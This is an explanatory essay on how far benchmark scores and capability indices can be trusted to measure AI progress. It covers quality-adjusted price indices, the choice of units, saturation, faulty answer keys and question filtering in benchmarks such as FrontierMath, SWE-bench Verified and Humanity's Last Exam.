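# How reliable are benchmark-based estimates of AI progress? Quality adjustment, deflators and sources of bias

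## What is a trend in AI capability, and why would it need adjusting?

Estimates of how fast artificial intelligence is improving are mostly based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. For instance, GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that are hard for specialists.

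A single score describes one model on one test. To get a trend, researchers plot scores against model release dates, usually keep only models that were the best available when released, and fit a line. The slope of the line is the rate of progress.

Few benchmarks last long enough for this. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks. Contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, lets the model score well on problems it could not otherwise solve.

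To draw a longer trend line, Epoch AI combines several dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score. Epoch estimates the scores with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. Using data from September 2026, Epoch fitted two lines. One covers thirteen reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It climbs 14 points a year, from OpenAI's o1-mini at 137 points in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. The other covers ten older, non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and climbs 6 points a year.

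Most releases don't affect either line because they don't beat the highest earlier score. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 points in July 2026, higher than all but two of the models in the fit, but it is excluded because a model released six weeks earlier had scored 162.5. The estimated acceleration also depends on how the analyst splits the data. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put it at 90%, while the increase from 6 to 14 points a year is an acceleration of about 130%.

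### Prices and quality

Customers buy AI by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and sellers quote prices per million tokens. Measuring how much AI the economy produces, or how much more of it a dollar buys than it did last year, requires combining those prices with some measure of how good the models are.

Economists met this problem earlier with computers. If a new computer costs the same as the old one but is much faster, the true price of the computer has dropped (Byrne and Reinsdorf, 2017, *Does Growing Mismeasurement Explain Disappointing Growth?*). Quality adjustment corrects for this. It matters when statisticians convert nominal figures, which are in the money of the day, into real ones, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Quantity estimates* entry defines as estimates that exclude the effects of price changes. They usually do this by dividing by a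 deflator, a price index for the goods in question. If the deflator understates how fast quality-adjusted prices are falling, measured real output grows too slowly.

Nominal and real growth in AI can differ enormously. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Spending grew far more slowly.

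Two common ways to build the deflator are a matched-model index and a hedonic index. A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both periods. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Adjustment for Import and Export Computer Price Indexes* explains that if the product stays the same, a change in its price cannot come from a change in its features. A hedonic index lets the products change. It uses regression to estimate how price varies with measured characteristics, and then uses that estimate to work out what a product with given characteristics would have cost in the earlier period.

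The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* (consumer price index) illustrates the procedure with televisions. A shop replaces a 27-inch tube set priced at $250 with a 42-inch high-definition plasma set priced at $1,250. Without adjustment, the price has risen by 400%. The bureau uses the prices of many other sets to estimate what each feature is worth, and concludes that the plasma set would have cost about $1,345 in the earlier period. Compared with that estimate, the price has fallen by 7.1%.

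The same reasoning applies to two imaginary AI models. Model A sells for $10 per million tokens for two years. Model B goes on sale in the second year at the same price, with twice the capability.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Price of A (capability 1) | $10 | $10 |
| Price of B (capability 2) | not on sale | $10 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest price per unit of capability, as an index | 100 | 50 |

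Only A is on sale in both years, and its price has not changed, so the matched-model index stays at 100. The quality-adjusted calculation compares B's price with an estimate of what B would have cost in year one. If price rises in proportion to capability, that estimate is $20. B costs $10, so the price of capability has halved. If a customer spends $1,000 in each year and switches to B, their real purchases stay flat under the first index and double under the second.

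The two indices differ only because A's price stayed the same. If A's seller had cut it to $5 to compete with B, the matched-model index would also have recorded the halving. So the method can work tolerably in markets where old products get cheaper as better ones arrive. AI does not seem to be such a market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of posted prices, finds that new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass while the older models' prices barely move, so the matched-model index misses most of the decline.

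The halving does not hold for customers whose work A already did perfectly well, because they gain little from B. The economics blog Conversable Economist raises this concern more generally about the AI production figures, noting that hedonic adjustment tracks the quality of what firms produce, while extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point.

### What "twice" assumes

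The example depends entirely on the word "twice", but the ratio between two models' scores can vary widely from one benchmark to another, even when both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath and its older o3-mini scored 11%, both at their high reasoning setting, which would make GPT-5 about two and a half times as good. On OTIS Mock AIME, an easier set of competition problems, they scored 91% and 77%, a ratio of 1.2. If both models had sold at the same price per token, the price per unit of capability would have fallen by 59% on the first test and 15% on the second.

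Ratios between scores on a capability scale are not meaningful either. Epoch AI chose the numbers on the ECI for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. The ratio of these scores would make GPT-5 about 15% more capable. Subtracting 110 from every score would leave the underlying estimates unchanged but put the models at 20 and 40, which would make GPT-5 twice as capable. Differences between scores are still meaningful, as they are for calendar years. A gap of ten years means the same thing in any millennium, even though the year 2000 is not twice as late as the year 1000.

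Renumbering the scale leaves the 20-point gap unchanged, and a hedonic index uses only gaps. Suppose the regression finds that each extra point adds 3.5% to a model's price. Twenty points then double the price, so a model 20 points above A would have cost $20 in year one, and a price of $10 in year two is a halving. This result doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is. It doesn't depend on the size of the unit either, because if the points were half as large, there would be 40 of them, each adding about 1.7%. Zhu notes in *The Price of Intelligence* that the scale's origin and unit are arbitrary, and that neither affects the index as long as both stay fixed over time.

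Uneven stretching does affect it. If the scale exaggerates this one gap, and B is really only 10 points above A, then B would have cost about $14 in year one and the fall is 29%. Epoch intends the gaps on its scale to be even, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Whether the gaps are even in practice depends on the statistical model that produced them.

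Benchmarks therefore have two different uses, which are easily confused. In Epoch's trend lines, the capability scale is itself the measure of progress, and no price data are needed. A hedonic price index measures the change in price and uses the scale only to account for quality. Zhu fitted a scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models and then joined it to the posted prices. If a scale exaggerates the gap between models, the error directly affects the slope of a capability trend. In a price index, the error also affects the estimated value of a point, which comes from the same scale, so it may shrink or grow before it reaches the result.

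### Ranking, distance and rate

Saying that model B is better than model A only ranks them. Saying that B is as far above A as A was above its predecessor compares distances, which a correct ranking does not establish. A claim that models improve by 14 points a year gives a rate. Estimating that rate requires distances between models that may never have been tested on the same benchmarks, and a defensible choice of which models and dates to include in the trend line.

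The capability scale in Zhu's study uses ten anchor benchmarks, taken by both older and newer models, to link scores from different years. Six of them showed a pattern consistent with contamination, so Zhu refitted the scale without them. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, where 1 means an identical order. But the estimated rate of price decline dropped by more than half under two of the three methods Zhu used to handle measurement error. Under the third, which was specified in advance, the drop was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So when two capability scales agree on which models are ahead, as they usually do, that is weak evidence that either measures the pace of progress correctly.

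A trend can be sound even when the order of neighbouring models is in doubt. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap so much that there is little basis for saying which model is stronger. Swapping the two scores would hardly change the slope of a trend line fitted to thirteen models spanning 21 months.

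An estimated rate of progress can be wrong even when the measured gaps between models from the same year are correct. Suppose the 2025 tests measure the gaps among that year's models perfectly, and the 2026 tests do the same for theirs, but an error in linking the two sets of tests gives every 2026 model 3 points too many. Comparisons within each year are still correct, but the estimated annual rate of progress is 3 points too high.

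### Constant and changing bias

That error distorts the trend because it affects only one year's models. If every model in both years had received 3 extra points, the line would be 3 points higher but just as steep. In general, a constant bias shifts the level of a trend, and only a bias that changes over time alters its slope. Contamination therefore inflates the measured rate of progress if it gets worse each year, but not if it raises old and new models' scores equally.

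The rule also applies to changes in the slope. Growth in US labour productivity slowed by about 1¾ percentage points a year after 2004, and some observers attributed this to statistics that failed to capture improvements in information technology. Byrne and Reinsdorf describe considerable mismeasurement of that sort, but point out that it existed before 2004 and could explain the slowdown only if growth was mismeasured by more afterwards. They found no evidence that, on balance, it was.

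To extend the example of models A and B, suppose a new model with double the capability of the last enters at $10 every year, while older models keep their prices. The matched-model index stays flat. It does not show that the price per unit of capability halves each year, so after four entries its level is 16 times too high. Its slope is also wrong, but by the same amount every year, so it gives no false sign of a speed-up or slowdown. If the doublings then start to arrive every two years, the index still stays flat and does not show the slowdown, because the bias has shrunk along with the pace of progress.

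A bias leaves the slope of a trend unchanged only if it is constant in the unit of the trend. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to relate capability to scores, contamination that lifts a score from 92% to 95% adds about four times as much apparent capability as contamination that lifts a score from 50% to 53%. A steady bias of 3 percentage points in raw scores can therefore be a growing bias on the capability scale.

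Epoch holds that only relative changes in the ECI's slope are meaningful, not its absolute value, so the key result is that the slope rose about 2.3-fold, from 6 to 14 points a year. If an error added 2 points a year to both periods, the measured slopes would be 8 and 16. The difference would still be 8 points a year, but the slope would appear to have only doubled.

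## Does the rate of progress depend on the benchmark and the unit chosen?

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% on the same benchmark. Whether progress is slowing, steady or accelerating depends on the unit an analyst uses to plot these results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Change each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | +25, +12.5, +6.25 points |
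| Error rate | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | halves |
| Expected tasks up to the first failure | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | +2, +4, +8 |
| Log-odds of success | 0 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 2.71 | +1.10, +0.85, +0.76 |

Accuracy in percentage points gives every extra task solved the same weight, and by that measure each year's gain is half the previous one. The rate of progress is constant when measured in halvings of the error rate, which give the same weight to equal proportional cuts in failures, so going from 50 failures per hundred tasks to 25 counts as much as going from 2 to 1.

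If tasks arrive at random and one failure does not make the next more likely, the expected number of tasks up to and including the first failure is one divided by the error rate. This unit suits someone who values long runs without a failure, and it rises by more each year than the year before.

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, two improvements are equal if they multiply the odds by the same factor. Here the odds go from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, so the factors are 3, 2.3 and 2.1, and progress slows a little. The S-shaped curve used in the ECI is based on the same assumption for each benchmark.

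Forecasts also depend on the unit. If the gain in year five equals the gain in year four, the next model's predicted score is 100% when the gain is measured in percentage points, 96.9% when it is measured as a halving of errors, 97.0% in log-odds and 95.8% in run length.

The same choice of unit arises with real data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of these horizons before looking for acceleration, so a horizon that keeps doubling every seven months counts as steady progress, although it would keep accelerating if plotted in hours. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the reasoning models'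 gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold growth in the horizon every year, so the same progress is linear in ECI points and exponential in hours.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of the usual measures can settle whether AI as such is accelerating. That would take an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in what is being measured. The ECI is meant to be such a scale. But a benchmark score is only related to what people care about through the ability that the test measures. A higher score is evidence of a better model even if the score tracks that ability loosely and the ability loosely tracks what people care about. Distances between scores are meaningful in the same way only if both relationships are almost exact.

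Gains in raw benchmark scores are hard to translate into gains in capability, because the designer decides how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. Lizka Vaintrob's post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath as an example. On a set of 300 problems, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. An analyst would have to look at the problems to find out.

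Elo ratings, originally used in chess, have a clearer meaning. A lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Ratios of the underlying quantity, Bradley–Terry strength, are also meaningful, because doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. But a player can win reliably without being much better. *General capability* gives the example of two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, which implies a large Elo gap. If the employer can only detect differences of 50%, the gap is small, even though Alice is still 10% more productive.

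In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the assumed curve. On a standard logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% is two. Lewis notes that in the paper that introduced the method, a straight line cut off at the floor and ceiling fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did. Using the straight line instead would probably not change the broad trend much. It is harder to dismiss that the original scale made the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The paper suggested that sparse data on early models might be the cause. Lewis argues that the distances follow from modelling assumptions, and that there was never a reason to expect them to match how impressive people found each jump.

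Log-loss measures how well a language model predicts the next fragment of text, based on the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. The unit is exact, but it is only weakly linked to how much a model's abilities have improved. Lewis compares it with vocabulary size in people, where learning a thousand words means much more to someone who knows 2,000 than to someone who knows 30,000.

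Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, but treating them as a direct measure of capability has odd consequences. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months have always added more hours to it than all previous progress.

The argument succeeds against claims about "capability" that specify nothing further. It does not show that all scales are equally arbitrary, and *General capability* concedes that AI capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. Common sense can rule out a distortion that large, but a much smaller one is enough to change the conclusion about acceleration. Log-odds and halvings of the error rate are similar scales, yet in the four-year example progress slows when measured in log-odds and is steady when measured in halvings.

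### Choosing a unit by its use

The best way to choose a unit is to measure something people want, such as human time replaced, money saved or failures avoided, rather than trying to measure capability in general.

Suppose a firm gives the four models from the example 1,000 separate tasks a year and pays $100 to repair each failure. Its annual repair bill falls from $50,000 to $25,000, then $12,500, then $6,250. The savings shrink each year, so percentage points are the right unit for this firm and the slowdown is real. A second firm sells a product that works only if ten tasks in a row succeed. The product's success rate rises from 0.1% to 5.6%, then 26%, then 52%, with each year's gain larger than the last. For this firm the same four models show accelerating progress, although one more halving of the error rate would raise the success rate to 73%, a smaller gain than the year before.

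Vaintrob's post accepts some measures on these grounds, including time horizons, the profits of AI agents and studies of how much faster people work with AI. Lewis takes a similar position, judging economic indicators the least bad summary and recommending that people argue about specific questions, each in its own units.

I think the reply works, but only for the use that supplied the unit.

The repair bills support a conclusion only about repair bills, and a general claim that AI is speeding up would need similar results across many uses. Even a natural unit can mean less than its name suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor who lacks context, so an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can replace eight hours of an experienced employee's day.

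### A gap that closes in one unit and widens in another

The unit also affects whether cheap models appear to be catching up with expensive ones. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare two stylised developers in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The leader triples its investment in training computation every year, while the other spends a constant amount. Both benefit equally from better chips, which give 1.36 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective each year. The leader's effective computation therefore grows about 11.4-fold a year and the constant spender's about 3.8-fold, so the constant spender needs about 1.8 years to match one year of the leader's growth.

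Loss falls as a power of effective computation C, so the gap between the two developers is

A·C_cheap^(−α) − A·C_leader^(−α),

where A and α are positive constants and α is less than 1. Both terms shrink towards zero as computation grows, so the gap peaks once and then closes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any metric that has an upper limit and never falls as computation rises, because both developers end up against the same ceiling.

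If a metric has no upper limit, the gap between the leader and other developers closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, where C is a developer's computation, given some conditions on how smoothly the metric grows. Each developer's log C rises in a straight line over time, and the leader's line is steeper, so the gap widens forever if the metric is proportional to log C. If the metric is proportional to log log C, the gap settles at a constant.

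Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the error rate can keep halving indefinitely. In the paper's approximation, the number of halvings rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, and each halving requires roughly 90 times as much computation. The developers' accuracies therefore converge even as the gap between them in halvings grows. Time horizons have no upper limit either. If a task consists of many independent steps, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so the horizon is closely related to the run lengths in the four-year example.

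Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data. They start both developers level at GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the leader's time horizon double every seven months. Their constants give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon: leader / cheaper | Success on a one-hour task: leader / cheaper | Cheaper developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 / 0.4 hours | 51% / 29% | 0.9 years |
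| 4 | 11 / 1.3 hours | 89% / 56% | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 1,325 / 18 hours | 99.8% / 92.4% | 3.6 years |

The gap in success rates on one-hour tasks grows from 22 percentage points to 33 and then shrinks to 7, while the gap in time horizons grows from under an hour to more than 1,300 hours. A customer with only one-hour tasks would eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, but one who wants to delegate months of work would have more reason every year.

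The paper stresses that these estimates are stylised. They assume that spending diverges exponentially and that algorithms spread to everyone. If leading developers keep their best methods secret, lower-spending developers will fall further behind. If the leader's revenue stops justifying the expense, the gap in computation may shrink. The theorem about ceilings matters more for interpreting benchmarks. Under these assumptions, percentage scores must eventually converge, so a narrowing gap in scores is weak evidence that lower-spending developers are catching up in any other sense.

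### Different subjects, different rates

Even when the unit is the same, the rate varies with the subject of the test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published benchmark results in several fields. For science questions, mathematics and programming, horizons were doubling every two to six months, or growing fourfold to 64-fold a year. On the Mock AIME competition problems, the doubling time was about three months. For Tesla's self-driving software, it was about 20 months, or growth of roughly 50% a year.

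In computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in mathematics and programming. They lagged by about two years but were growing at a similar pace.

The smaller differences between these rates may be noise. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and METR's Thomas Kwa supplied them for one mathematics benchmark by working through 28 questions. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The gap between three months and 20 months is too large for these problems alone to explain, though the driving figure is based on distances between human interventions in Teslas, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead. METR could not estimate a useful horizon for video questions because a video's length hardly predicted whether models would answer correctly.

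More recent mathematics results are at the fast end of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which covers an online collection of mathematical programming problems, found that the longest horizon rose from 0.09 hours in March 2025 to 4.28 hours in March 2026. The fitted doubling time was about 75 days.

Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the subject tested. In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. An index based on WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before then, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics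 and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. The acceleration may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

A general index has the same problem because its results depend on its mix of tests. Anthropic's own capability index differs from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software do not show which field is further ahead, because Epoch scales them to the same level as its general index. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

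### Which comparisons survive a change of unit

Every conversion in the four-year example is monotone, meaning it keeps the models in the same order. Some claims about progress hold under any monotone conversion, while others hold only under a plain rescaling, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

| Claim | Plain rescaling | Any monotone change |
|---|---|---|
| B is ahead of A | holds | holds |
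| B overtook A in March | holds | holds |
| B reached A's level nine months later | holds | holds |
| Progress has accelerated | holds | can fail |
| The gap between A and B is narrowing | holds | can fail |
| B is twice as capable as A | can fail | can fail |

Claims about when a model reached a given level do not depend on the unit, because changing the unit changes only the number assigned to that level. The lag in Fogelson and colleagues' example is therefore the same in every unit. It doubles between year two and year four, and doubles again by year eight, even as the gap in success rates closes.

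The choice of unit affects an abrupt acceleration less than a gradual one. If the slope of a trend suddenly doubles, a smooth change of unit multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the slope still doubles. For three of Epoch's measures, the best-fitting trend has a sudden change in slope between non-reasoning and reasoning models. However, several curves that bend gradually also fitted well, so the change may not have been abrupt. Lewis also suggests that the break may come from the tests, since benchmarks that reward multi-step reasoning became common at about the time reasoning models arrived.

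Changing the unit doesn't affect how models rank, but changing the tasks can. Vaintrob's post describes two Gemini 3 models, Flash and Pro, that each seemed to do better on a different part of FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, and the other solved about 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

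## Which faults in a benchmark bend its trend, and in which direction?

Even when analysts agree on a unit and a set of tasks, faults in a benchmark can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Many faults distort later scores by a different amount than earlier ones, because the size of the distortion depends on how high the models already score.

### Saturation

Suppose the chance p that a model solves a task follows a logistic curve, as Epoch's scale assumes:

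p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success responds to capability. The slope of the curve is a·p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, a small gain in capability raises a score of 95% about a fifth as much as it raises a score of 50%. A larger gain that lifts one model from 50% to 73% would lift another from 95% to 98%.

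If capability rises steadily, raw scores rise slowly at first and slow down again near the ceiling, because a given gain in capability raises the score as little at 5% as at 95%. With equal yearly gains in capability, a score can go from 5% to 13%, 28% and then 51%, which looks like acceleration.

Converting scores to log-odds removes this distortion if the curve is right, but it magnifies noise. On a test of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. So saturation mainly makes the slope uncertain on a capability scale.

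Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so they lose their usefulness gradually. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes a formal model in which a task separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their capability. Tasks that all the leading models solve, or that all of them fail, do not help to compare them. A test of 500 tasks may have only 50 that still separate the best models, which makes it much less precise than its size suggests.

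Akhtar and colleagues built an index of saturation for their 60 benchmarks. The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. They count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on how the index calculates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. Take a benchmark with 500 tasks on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%. The index treats it as having about 22 tasks and gives it a score of 0.77, which is high. With all 500 tasks, the score would be 0.003, in the lowest band. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of tasks, the order of the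 benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. So the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark counts as saturated even if five models cluster at 40%. A new kind of model could still score far higher than that, which would be impossible if the five scores were 99%.

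A benchmark's age and its number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size comes partly from how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index for the same gap. The effect of age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this simple comparison was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private had no detectable effect, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

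### Wrong answer keys

Suppose correct solutions are marked wrong on a share w of a benchmark's tasks, usually because the answer key is wrong, and models never give the key's wrong answer. A model that solves a share p of the remaining tasks then scores (1 − w)p, so even a perfect model scores only 1 − w.

In percentage points, this shrinks every gain by the same proportion. If 10% of the tasks are faulty, a gain of 20 points on the sound tasks appears as 18. The damage is greater when an analyst converts the scores to log-odds and assumes that the ceiling is 100%. For small gains, the share of true progress that remains visible is

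(1 − p) / (1 − p + wp),

which falls as models improve. With 10% faulty tasks:

| Accuracy on sound tasks | Reported score | Share of true progress visible in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 91% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 9% |

Errors in a benchmark's answer key make scores plateau even when models keep improving steadily. The plateau looks like saturation, but it comes at a score that should still leave plenty of room to improve.

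Even a benchmark that specialists wrote and vetted can have a large share of faulty problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the problems, Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. This version addresses errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

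If each of those errors made the benchmark reject the right answer, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version, or above 62% on Tier 4, its hardest part. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 88% on the corrected Tier 4.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The formula above predicts this. If 42% of the tasks had been unsolvable, correcting them would turn a score of 20% into 34% and a score of 50% into 86%. The order stays the same but the gap grows from 30 points to 52, so checking only the rankings would not have revealed a problem with the old version.

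Corrections can also distort a trend. A trend line that combines old models' scores on the faulty version with new models' scores on the corrected version would jump in June 2026 even if capability had not changed. Epoch avoided this for a selection of notable models by rescoring them on the corrected version.

FrontierMath's errors are not unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for missing or ambiguous instructions, computing environments that lacked what the task required, and grading that rejected good answers or accepted bad ones. It found a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks.

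The agent makes mistakes too, so this figure is approximate. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, had proposed independently. The agent found 14 of the maintainers' 21 issues, and 58% of its own findings matched one of them. Some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The agent had an advantage in this comparison because it could read records of models attempting the tasks, whereas in the audit of 168 benchmarks it saw only the tasks.

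The rate of major issues varied from 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding to about 42% in both medicine and safety. If these differences are even roughly right, medical benchmarks will tend to level off at lower scores than mathematical ones. An analyst comparing the two could wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving at medicine, when the models had already answered all the sound questions correctly.

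When Wang and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the rankings changed. The simple formula does not predict a change in rankings because it assumes that every model fails every faulty task. But some models pass faulty tasks by guessing or remembering what the grader accepts.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. Each of its 500 tasks asks a model to repair an open-source Python program, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions,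 and others check for repairs to bugs that the description leaves out.

Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share of invalid tasks at 5–10%. On OpenAI's figure, a model working only from the task descriptions could score at most about 84%.

A ceiling below 100% can make a large improvement look like a slowdown. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit. If the ceiling was 84% and the models solved none of the flawed tasks, their failure rate on the sound tasks fell from about 10% to 3%.

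### Questions chosen because current models fail them

Designers who want a benchmark to last often try draft questions on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Scores on such a test therefore start near zero, however capable the models are.

Suppose a benchmark designer drafts 1,000 questions, discards the 800 that today's best model answers correctly, and publishes the other 200. A year later, a new model can answer 900 of the original 1,000, including 100 of the published questions. The best score has risen from 0% to 50% on the published test, but would have risen only from 80% to 90% on the full set.

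Some of the rise would occur without any progress. Models' answers vary between attempts, so the model that failed all 200 questions during selection would probably get a few right if it tried again. A different model of equal ability would do even better, because it would not have failed exactly the same questions. Selection can therefore also affect rankings by putting the models used in the filter at a disadvantage. This part of the bias disappears once the comparison no longer includes those models. The rest lasts longer, because the published questions are concentrated in a range of difficulty just too hard for the old models, and scores rise quickly as models improve through that range.

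Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, used such a filter. The paper introducing it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports that contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write questions, and that about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human review. The paper acknowledges that this design partly caused the low scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full set in early 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

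The rise of 66 points in under two years combines progress with the effects of the filter and a change in test conditions. The effect of the test conditions is the easiest to estimate. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces results from Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists that model's score as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and code execution, and the model could use up to three million tokens. If tools raise Claude Fable 5.2's score by about the same amount, they account for about 8 of the 66 points.

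The filter's contribution is harder to estimate, because that would require scores on an unfiltered sample of the draft questions. The filter cannot account for the whole rise, since models that had no part in the selection, and came out more than a year later, were still gaining on questions that earlier models got wrong. But the rise from 8% to 74.2% does not measure how fast AI has improved at academic questions in general.

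Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because models nearly always fail these, however easy they are. If 5% of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and the models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21%, and later reviewers have to find the faulty questions among the hard ones. Scores on the test will then rise too fast at first and level off too early.

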